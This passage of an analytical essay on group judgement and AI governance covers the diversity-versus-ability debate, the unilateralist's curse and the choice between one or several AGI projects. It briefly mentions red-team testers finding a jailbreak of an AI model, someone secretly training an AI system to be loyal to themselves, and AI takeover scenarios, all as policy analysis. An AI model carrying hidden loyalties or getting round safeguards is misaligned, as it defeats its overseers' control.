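In their simulation, 2,000 possible solutions form a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher is a rule that tries three different step sizes, each from 1 to 12, in a fixed order, which gives 1,320 possible searchers. For example, a searcher with steps 1, 4 and 11 that starts at point 194 first checks point 195 and moves there if the value is higher. If not, it checks 198. If 198 is better, it moves there, checks the point 11 steps further on, and then returns to its first step size. It stops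 when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. A searcher's ability is the average value of the points where it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

In a team, one searcher goes as far as it can, the next starts from there, and the team stops only when no member can find an improvement. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best individual searchers with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten averaged 94.53. The random team's lead grew to about two and a half points when step sizes could go up to 20. With teams of twenty and the original step sizes, the lead shrank to about one point.

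The best searchers did worse as a team than the random searchers because their step sizes overlapped, so where one got stuck, the others usually did too. The random team had more ways to get past such points, though its members were slightly weaker individually. In one run, individual scores ranged from 84.3 to 87.3 across all 1,320 searchers.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as an explanation for this result. They assumed that no searcher ever makes a solution worse, but that none can always find the best one. They also assumed that wherever one searcher gets stuck short of the best solution, some other searcher can improve on it, and that there is a single best searcher. They proved that there is then some team size at which a randomly drawn team beats a team of the best individuals from a large random pool. They summed up the finding as "diversity trumps ability."

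A coach choosing a relay team should pick the fastest runners, and many people draw the general lesson that the best team consists of the best individuals. On a modest reading by the philosopher Mayo-Wilson, Hong and Page showed that this lesson is not true merely by definition.

### Landemore's argument for including everyone

Many theorists defend democracy because it treats citizens as equals. The political theorist Hélène Landemore is among those who hold that democracy also needs to make good decisions to be legitimate. Hannon calls this group epistemic democrats in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*.

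Landemore, as Romaniega quotes her, argues that nobody knows which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can choose the right experts for them in advance. She takes from Hong and Page the idea that, under such conditions, differences in how people think matter more to a group than its members' individual ability. She has said that where the conditions of their theorem hold, a random group of people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins." In her view, the easiest way to get those differences is to let everybody take part in discussion and then decide by majority. Where the whole public can't meet, she favours representatives chosen by lot over elected ones, much like the citizens' assemblies that a later section examines.

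Landemore's point about uncertainty is good and doesn't depend on Hong and Page's theorem. A committee of virologists chosen to oversee one kind of experiment may be poorly equipped to oversee the next. But the claim that diversity matters more than ability needs evidence, and critics have attacked both the theorem and her use of it.

### Thompson's and Romaniega's objections

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Hong and Page had required only that some searcher would move on from any solution short of the best. In Thompson's counterexample, two mediocre solutions have the same value, so searchers can move between them forever without finding a better one. Requiring that no two solutions have the same value fixes the problem.

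The charge that the theorem is trivial is more serious. Thompson illustrates it with six searchers, one for each face of a die, where number 1 is the best. A random team chosen by rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly include all six. A team of the best 50 from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of number 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, 50 copies of a searcher can do no more than one. So the theorem compares all the searchers working together, who are assumed to always find the best solution, with one searcher, who is assumed to sometimes miss it. This has little to do with hiring, because no employer chooses between a varied staff and identical copies of one person.

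Hong and Page had said in their article that the identical copies arose from the simple version they presented, and that in a more general version the best searchers would merely be similar. That answers part of the complaint, but the theorem still assumes that one searcher can never make another's solution worse. This assumption matters most when people apply the theorem to politics.

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that no team member ever makes a solution worse, and Romaniega concentrates on that assumption. Because of it, the theorem doesn't model the filtering of bad reasoning, which is Landemore's reason for arguing that one more uninformed voice will at most delay a discussion. Romaniega builds a rival version in which one member of the diverse team sometimes makes a solution worse, and the team gives up when two members keep undoing each other's changes. A less diverse team whose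 members never make things worse then beats it. Romaniega does not think we can learn anything about real parliaments from either theorem. The rival version is meant to show that a small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion that the more diverse team does better.

Romaniega also finds a contradiction in Landemore's position. If the theorem's conditions hold and the random group is large enough, its members always end up agreeing on the best solution. Landemore accepts that real discussion rarely ends in agreement, so the conditions don't hold in the cases she cares about. She has also written that one more unit of diversity reduces a crowd's prediction error as much as one more unit of ability, but the laboratory forecasts above show how that can fail.

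### How Kuehn and Page replied

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid. He thinks she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but he values her discussion of the role of random selection in the result.

The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study* includes Page's full reply at the end. Page concedes that the article left out the condition about ties, but says social scientists usually ignore it because ties have zero probability when values are random. He calls the theorem's conditions "rather strong" and accepts that ability can also beat diversity. He argues that an extreme result is worth proving because the random team probably also wins most of the time in a wider range of cases around it, and says the simulation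 supports this.

Kuehn and Page have the stronger argument about ties, a small omission that is easy to fix. But a valid theorem can still be useless as evidence. Page once wrote that the claim was true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. The conclusion does follow from the assumptions with that certainty, but this is no reason to believe that a legislature or a safety board meets them. The simulation is better evidence because it compares ten different strong searchers with ten random ones, which is much closer to the choice an employer faces.

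Thompson also objects to the simulation. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing searchers' step sizes position by position. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on that measure, they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the random team succeeded because of its randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search.

### When expertise wins

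Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested and rejected that explanation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They built teams whose step sizes covered as many of the available numbers as possible, and these teams did much better than random ones because they had many different ways to move on. Hong and Page's measure of diversity had captured this badly, because it counted two searchers as completely different if they had the same three steps in a different order.

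Grim and colleagues also repeated the original experiment on 1,000 random circles, with teams of nine. The random team averaged 94.82 and the team of the best searchers 92.53, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. The simulation result is therefore solid. But they also found that the best searchers' step sizes changed from circle to circle. On one circle, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their step sizes, while on the next two, none of the nine best had either number. A searcher's success on one circle was luck and did not predict how it would do on another.

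Real expertise carries over from one problem to the next. An engineer who can judge this year's cars should be able to judge next year's. To model this, Grim and colleagues made the circle smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values and a searcher could improve step by step. They set random values at only some of the points, for example about every fifth one, and joined them with straight lines. On these smoother circles, the same kinds of searchers kept doing well. A step of 1 was good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12 for jumping across a valley.

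Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, the team of best performers beat the random team consistently but by a tiny margin, 0.760 to 0.756 in one setting. The random team regained the lead when searchers could draw on a much wider range of step sizes. It also did better when all members searched at the same time and the team continued from the best solution anyone had found. Random members worked better in larger teams, and the best performers worked better in smaller ones. Teams that mixed the two often did better than either kind.

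These results are good evidence against any general rule, whether it is that diversity trumps ability or that ability trumps diversity. They are weaker evidence about which real committee to choose, because nobody has measured how "smooth" the problem of AI safety is. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another, more critical replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

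Some tasks come close to Hong and Page's conditions. When testers look for a way past an AI model's safeguards, everyone can recognise a method that works, and a tester who finds nothing does little harm to the others' work. This makes a strong case for letting many different people try, as Amazon's discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak illustrates. Judging how much damage the method could do is different, because no test immediately shows the right answer, and a confident but mistaken member can pull the whole group away from it.

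### Settling too early

Adding people who think differently may not help for long if they all hear the same early results and give up on the same ideas. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations of this problem. In a simple version of his model, doctors choose between an old treatment that cures half of patients and a new one that is slightly better, but they don't know that the new one is better. Only doctors who think the new treatment is better try it. They report the results to their contacts, and everyone who hears the results revises their opinion.

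Even if the new treatment cures 55 per cent of patients, a trial on ten patients will, by chance, produce four or fewer cures about 26 per cent of the time. If every doctor hears about a few such trials, they may all abandon the treatment, and then nobody will produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor talks only to two neighbours, some will not hear about these results and will keep testing the treatment. Zollman found that communities with fewer links were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the better treatment.

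Zollman later compared this with research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in people's stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman also found that stubborn researchers can protect a community in the same way, because they keep testing an unpopular idea. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected can stay divided long after the evidence is clear.

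In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how much the effect depended on the numbers Zollman chose. They found that less communication helped only when the problem was hard because there were few researchers, the trials were small or the two options were almost equally good. In easier cases, well-connected communities were about as accurate and reached the answer faster. The Zollman effect is therefore a poor reason for keeping results secret in general. Early research on a dangerous technology may well be one of the hard cases, with few trials and noisy evidence, but secrecy would also stop one laboratory from learning about another's accident. Within the model, the mistake lasts only because researchers stop testing the better option. A funder can therefore let everyone see all the results and pay one team to keep testing the option that the others have given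 up.

### What would an institution have to secure?

A panel needs a question with a right answer, and its members need to know what that question is. Whether a model will be misused is such a question, but philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have right answers at all. Even if they do, a single vote on "should we withdraw the model?" combines a question of fact with one of value, so nobody can tell whether a narrow majority reflects doubt about the facts or disagreement about priorities.

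Somebody also has to check that the members do better than chance on this kind of question. Hannon discusses a puzzle about this from the philosopher Fabienne Peter. If a town has an engineer who can tell whether a planned bridge will stand, it doesn't need to vote. If nobody can tell, nobody seems able to show that the voters are usually right. Hannon suggests one way out, which is to test a procedure on questions whose answers people agree on and then extend the result to disputed ones. Forecasting tournaments, which a later section examines, run such tests on events whose outcomes are soon known. Extending the result means forecasting that the procedure will also work on the new questions. A good record on elections would be some reason to trust a panel about a new virus, but a much weaker one than a good record on laboratory accidents.

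Keeping the members' errors independent is harder. Discussion lets members learn what the others know, which usually improves their individual judgements. But it also leaves them relying on the same evidence, which makes their judgements more alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A panel can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion if each member writes down an estimate before the discussion and another after it. Choosing members who use different methods, and having them run separate tests, reduces shared error more than choosing members from different employers who have all read the same report.

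A panel that meets all these conditions still does not need any power of its own. A minister could consult 101 independent advisers, always follow the majority, and be right exactly as often as the majority is. The mathematics therefore supports collecting many judgements, which a single decision-maker can also do. The case for distributing authority depends on whether people with the final say seek out independent advisers and change their minds when those advisers disagree with them.

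## What goes wrong when one person or body decides?

Critics of centralised authority doubt that a minister with the final say would keep listening to independent advisers, and some would object even if the minister did. Some of their arguments are epistemic: a single decision-maker will judge worse than a system in which others can overrule it. Others concern legitimacy, since even someone with good judgement may have no right to decide for everyone else. Only the arguments about legitimacy would apply to a ruler who never made a mistake.

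### Bad news on its way up

Bad news tends to get lost or softened as it moves up a hierarchy. Suppose a warning about a laboratory has to go through four officials to reach a minister, and each passes it on 80 per cent of the time. The warning then reaches the minister about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

The minister may also read too much into silence. Suppose the initial chance of a serious fault is 10 per cent, and laboratory staff always report a fault and never raise false alarms. Because some warnings don't reach the minister, hearing nothing should lower the minister's estimate only to about 6 per cent. A minister who assumes that every warning gets through would conclude that there is no fault.

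Fewer warnings get through when leaders punish the people who bring them. The economist Glen Weyl (2019) gives the example of the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. On his account, Stalin and his planners meant to take only surplus grain to pay for industry, but they took food and seed that people needed to survive. They believed early warnings of shortages were lies spread by Ukrainian nationalists, so they often punished the people who gave them. Others then kept quiet, and by the time the evidence was overwhelming, it was too late.

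Historians disagree about how much Stalin was misled. Some think he knew that people were starving and used the famine to break Ukrainian resistance. If they are right, better information would not have saved the victims, and the famine is an example of unchecked power more than of filtered news.

Officials filter bad news before it reaches a leader. Dividing authority among ten companies does not solve this, because officials inside each company filter the news too. Channels that bypass the hierarchy help, and a single leader who wants to hear bad news can send inspectors, open an anonymous line or read the newspapers. But the same leader can close these channels when the news becomes embarrassing, unless someone who does not depend on the leader controls them.

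### Power and the people who hold it

Most people behave reasonably well partly because they need other people's cooperation. A company that cheats its customers loses them, and a minister who ignores voters loses office. Someone who controlled a technology so powerful that they no longer needed anyone else's cooperation would escape these pressures. Even a person who started with good intentions could then gradually come to behave very badly without meeting resistance.

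Societies deliberately shield some decision-makers from political pressure. Governments cannot sack judges for unpopular rulings, and many central banks set interest rates without asking ministers, who might want lower rates before an election. But these officials have narrow powers, and appeal courts or legislatures can correct them. Their example supports protecting decision-makers from particular pressures, but not from all correction.

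Great power also attracts people who would abuse it. Suppose 5 per cent of people would abuse a powerful post and are four times as likely as others to seek it. They would then make up about 17 per cent of the candidates (4 × 5/(4 × 5 + 95)). Voters and appointment committees can screen out some of them, but these candidates have good reason to hide their intentions.

Creating more posts does not solve this by itself. If chance alone decides which candidates get ten such posts, at least one would-be abuser gets in about 85 per cent of the time. The public is therefore worse off than with one post if each holder can act alone. If six of the ten must agree before anything happens, the chance that would-be abusers hold six or more posts is only about 0.3 per cent. That figure assumes that one appointment does not affect the next, so it does not apply if a clique can appoint its friends.

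### Assumptions that nobody notices

Weyl mainly criticises technocracy, the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy. Every formal model leaves things out, often without its users noticing. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, economic planners steered the economy using the past relationship between inflation and employment, assuming it would hold while they relied on it. But businesses changed their behaviour in response to the policy, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high.

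Weyl values technical knowledge, but he wants experts to design systems that outsiders can understand and criticise, even if those systems perform a little worse. But the people who explained the planners' mistake, such as Robert Lucas, were economists too, so rival experts can sometimes expose a hidden assumption without much help from the public. Weyl's stronger argument is that if the public may judge only the results of a plan, a disaster has to happen before anyone reconsiders it.

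*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that research on threats to human survival can hide value judgements in its definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. An official who adopted risk estimates based on it would also adopt a view about what makes the future worth having. Cremer and Kemp accept that Bostrom stated his values openly, which makes them easier to challenge, but they think later definitions, which refer only to humanity's "potential", conceal similar values.

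Heads of AI companies can also present their own choices as facts about the future. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. Both are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". Barkett argues that both men present AGI as the next step in human history rather than as something particular companies are choosing to build. Altman explains its origins with the words "deep learning worked", leaving out the investment and the competing lines of research. Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" towards democratic values and that AI can help it get there sooner.

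If Barkett is right, this way of writing presents a decision as a forecast. A company that says AGI is coming anyway seems to have less need to justify building it. The forecast can also help bring AGI about by attracting money and staff, much as the electricity planners Collingridge describes created the demand they had predicted.

The evidence for Barkett's interpretation is thin because it comes from a close reading of two essays, with no other company for comparison and no information about whether readers were persuaded. Barkett accepts that the essays may partly be ordinary signals to investors. Amodei also qualified the remark about democracy, calling it "at least" a "statistical tendency" if not inevitable. And a claim of inevitability may be partly true, since one company's restraint will not stop AGI if its rivals continue. Barkett wants public forums where companies must name the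 points at which they could choose differently and must appear as businesses with their own interests. Such forums would be useful whichever interpretation of the essays is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so if they do share an assumption, adding a third company like them would not expose it.

### The right to decide

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind. Anyone who controlled a dominant AI system could put the rest of the world in a similar position. Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, since that decision depends on values as well as forecasts.

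Weyl applies this argument to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compares it to asking how to ensure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. He thinks people who ask that question accept the dictator too readily, and should instead design institutions that stop anyone from holding so much power. This is a fair warning, but alignment research is still worthwhile, because if somebody is going to build a very powerful system, it matters a great deal whether the system does what its makers want, however many makers there are.

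People accept that pilots must obey a single air traffic controller, because the controller has a limited job under rules that a legislature can change. A single body can therefore have a right to decide if it answers to the people it affects. Dividing authority among several bodies does not guarantee that they answer to those people. Five private companies may stop one another from dominating while each decides, without asking the public, how much danger to impose on it.

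### Emergency powers

Fear makes it easier to justify centralised authority. Cremer and Kemp describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and reducing scrutiny. They point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which widened the powers of the security services, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expect the reflex to be stronger when the threat is human extinction.

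Cremer and Kemp consider nuclear weapons the best evidence of how governments behave in that situation. The American president alone can order a nuclear attack, which the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". The government also built up secrecy on an unprecedented scale. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but think it weakened democratic control of the armed forces.

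There are serious reasons to let one person order a nuclear launch, but they don't rule out requiring a second official's consent for a first strike. A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, so a president could not wait for Congress to vote before retaliating. A war is also less likely to start if fewer people can launch alone. President Truman took that power away from generals in August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. But a president considering a first strike usually has time to get a second official's consent, and requiring it would let that official block a launch without being able to order one alone.

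Some of the secrecy was sensible, because publishing a bomb design would have helped other countries, but that does not justify excluding critics who had security clearance.

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, and say that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions. This overstates what the study measured. *Emergencies* (2021), the published version, covers the powers that constitutions grant, whether or not governments used them. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution from 0 to 1, based on whether a government in an emergency may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. They then compared these scores with deaths from disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people affected, population, income and several other differences.

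A score one standard deviation (0.183) higher across countries was associated with roughly 16 per cent more deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 29 per cent. This estimate comes from e^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16, where 0.807 is the increase in the natural logarithm of deaths associated with an increase of 1 in the score. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association.

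Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext. They give the example of Rafael Trujillo, who declared martial law after a hurricane hit the Dominican Republic and used the disaster to entrench a long dictatorship. They interpret their figures as evidence of cause and effect, and checked that disaster-prone countries had not written stronger powers into their constitutions.

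But the study's method does not remove every lasting difference between countries. A state with a history of coups, for example, might both grant its government wide powers and build poor flood defences. The link between powers and deaths was also no different in years when a government had declared an emergency. That counts against the idea that governments abuse powers once they have them, although the estimate is imprecise. The study gives some reason to doubt that sweeping powers save lives, but it is weak evidence that they cause deaths, and weaker still about threats from new technology.

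Voigt himself (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, defends putting emergency powers into constitutions, arguing that frightened citizens and politicians overreact and that limits written in calmer times can restrain them. He reports that countries with no such provisions declare emergencies more often. In the Roman Republic, only the Senate could declare an emergency. The two consuls, who normally led the government, then appointed someone else as dictator for at most six months. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes that a parliament should need a larger majority each time it extends an emergency.

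Such rules allow quick action but let someone other than the person in charge end it. The order of 12 June 2026 had no such limit, and the department that issued it also decided when to lift it. Written limits can also fail. The Roman limit lasted for centuries, but Sulla and Julius Caesar later ruled as dictators without it.

### One AGI project or several?

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked whether Western countries should merge their efforts in this way, considering racing, security and the concentration of power.

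Companies that race each other may neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western rival to race. Hadshar and Davidson think this safety benefit of a single project is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and governments can slow several projects through regulation. Competition also gives companies a reason to find faults in each other's systems and publish safety research.

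The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might increase the American lead, which would leave more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own efforts. If merging sped up each side by six months, the lead would stay the same and both would have less time for safety work. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had set it up to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If so, an American crash programme could provoke China into racing.

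The main security concern is theft of model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the system. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it were very large, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson expect merging projects to make theft harder but to give China a stronger motive to attempt it. They therefore think a single project is more likely to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

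Their main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals best able to notice misconduct, such as someone secretly training an AI system to be loyal to themselves. It would leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best systems. It would also bring AGI closer to the US government, since a single project would not have to share the president's attention with others. A September 2026 New York Times headline, cited by Rendall and colleagues, reported Donald Trump's view that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI.

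Concentration alone does not prove that a catastrophe will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts one must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards for a single project, including internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and plans for responding to an attempt by insiders to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson would consider letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and banning the project from political lobbying. But they doubt that anyone could enforce such rules on a project that had become powerful enough to ignore them. A monopoly has no competitors forcing it to sell good products, so it does so only as long as its rules require it.

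They conclude, very tentatively, that merging would probably do more harm than good. They say they could be wrong if, for example, regulators fail to slow a race between companies, or only a central project can be made secure enough. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many other estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and expects a merger to reduce it, could accept their reasoning and still favour one project. They think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

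They deny that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Events in 2026 support their worry about power but also show that having several companies offers limited protection. Because Anthropic was separate from the government, it could refuse the Pentagon's demands and fight the consequences in court, which a government laboratory could hardly have done. Yet the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models off the market in one evening, so several companies under one government do not give the public several independent judges, even though they can disagree with that government.

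### An international project

Other work at Forethought favours a central project run by several countries. In *An international project to develop AGI*, William MacAskill argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on AGI and stops the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the plan, in which the United States would run the project day to day and other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

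The stakes would be highest if AGI quickly improved itself far beyond human ability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would then become, in effect, a world government. That possibility is a reason to prefer a project run by governments, because company boards are not designed to hold political power. It is also a reason to involve several democracies, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Member countries would have fixed, weighted votes under an agreement they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Forethought does not offer this as a complete case for such a project.

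The plan deals with the danger of a single ruler better than it deals with legitimacy. People outside the coalition would get a share of the benefits and a promise that the project would respect their countries' sovereignty, but no vote. They would depend on the coalition's goodwill, as Pettit's slave depends on a kind master's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that even members might lose control, since a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of them.

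Intelsat offers some hope that a temporary arrangement can end on time. Its members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. But Intelsat later faced competition from national and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables, which led its members to privatise it in 2001. An AGI project with a monopoly would have no such competitors, and if it also became stronger than its members, they could not enforce the deadline.

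## When does spreading authority make matters worse?

The strongest case for central control is that letting many people act alone may be more dangerous, even if a single decision-maker will hear bad news late, make mistakes and perhaps abuse the post. If any one of a hundred laboratories can release a dangerous virus, preventing its release requires all hundred to decide against it, whereas a central authority has to get only one decision right.

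In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of land. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this as an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, so the one who most overestimates the benefits of acting decides the outcome.

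### Acting alone and blocking alone

Suppose five laboratories are each considering whether to publish a method that would do harm on balance, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates the value with an error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A laboratory therefore publishes by mistake when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so at least one publishes 58 per cent of the time. With twenty laboratories, the figure is 97 per cent. This happens even though no laboratory is selfish or biased towards publishing. If the five laboratories instead vote and all follow the majority, they publish only when three or more are wrong, which happens 3 per cent of the time.

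A veto has the opposite effect. Suppose the method is worth +1 and any of the five can forbid publication. If each wrongly objects 16 per cent of the time, at least one of them blocks publication 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes protect a country's own interests, but others may be honest misjudgements of what is good for everyone.

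| Rule for the five laboratories | Chance that a harmful method (−1) gets out | Chance that a good method (+1) stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two together can publish | 18% | 0.3% |
| One chosen laboratory decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Only the laboratories' powers differ from row to row. Independent errors make a majority vote more accurate, as Condorcet's theorem shows, but they make it more dangerous to let each laboratory act alone. If all five laboratories shared the same error, the harmful method would get out only 16 per cent of the time. A government can therefore benefit from consulting many laboratories that use different methods, but can do harm by letting each one act on its own judgement.

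One laboratory deciding for everyone does much better than five that are each free to publish, even if that laboratory is chosen arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a rule under which the tallest person decides. A majority vote does better still, so the unilateralist's curse is a reason to remove the power to act alone, but it gives little support for relying on one person's judgement. It does support centralised authority in one sense, because the vote works only if nobody can go ahead after losing it.

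A veto is worthwhile when wrongly approving something is much worse than wrongly blocking it. Suppose half of all proposed publications are harmful and each laboratory judges 84 per cent of them correctly, as in the example. Giving every laboratory a veto then does less damage overall than a majority vote only if a harmful publication does at least about 18 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may well be true of a recipe for a lethal virus, but is unlikely to be true of most research.

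Those figures also hold only if everyone with a veto uses it honestly. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which argues for giving institutions a veto over military uses of research, concedes that governments could use such a power to suppress research into their own wrongdoing. In response, it proposes limiting the veto to specific military uses and admitting international observers. It also argues that the alternative is no governance at all, but a majority vote or a veto that can be appealed would also restrain military research.

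### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People who care about the common good and can act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse on average. They can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may not be enough, since people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes sharing the evidence is itself the dangerous act.

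People can also correct their own estimates. The winner of an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most, so careful bidders offer less than they think it is worth. A laboratory can make a similar correction by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favour of publishing. In one version of the model, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for an estimate above 1. If the five laboratories in the example waited for an estimate above 1, the harmful method would get out 11 per cent of the time instead of 58. The chance that nobody published the good method would rise from almost nothing to 3 per cent. To set such a threshold, though, a laboratory has to know roughly how many others could publish.

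Finally, people can keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

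Deciding who should vote is hard. The obvious voters are those who could carry out the plan, but it may affect millions of other people. Restricting the vote to those who could carry it out can also bias the result, because an organisation that thought a technology too dangerous to develop would have no vote on whether to use it. And if a country intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others may reasonably refuse to let it vote.

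### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a wider group of voters might have supported the leak. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when pressure to conform was strong enough to outweigh the unilateralist's curse.

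*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pressure to conform is still strong, since dissenters lose funding, promotion and friends. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The post is right that a general rule of deference would slow progress. But its examples are very different from releasing a virus, which can't be undone. A hospital could have stopped the handwashing the next day if Semmelweis had turned out to be wrong, and Petrov chose not to pass on an alarm that could have started a war. One commenter advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would protect dissent without letting every dissenter act alone.

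Ellsberg's case is harder because his leak was both a criticism and an act that nobody could undo. It also doesn't fit the model's assumption that people are simply making independent estimates of the common good. As another commenter on the post points out, many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Deferring to them would have let the people being criticized judge the criticism.

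Another objection is that sensible people already allow for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, also on LessWrong, considers scientists who might each publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others stay silent because they think the paper is harmful, their silence is strong evidence against publishing. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever they think, their silence is not evidence about the paper. The solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time, even when the paper looks good to them.

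If 15 scientists each judge papers correctly 75 per cent of the time, and half of the papers are harmful, a scientist who judges a paper to be good should publish it about 15 per cent of the time. The model implies that if they all reason this carefully, somebody will publish a harmful paper about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all simply follow their own judgement. A binding vote would reduce this to under 2 per cent.

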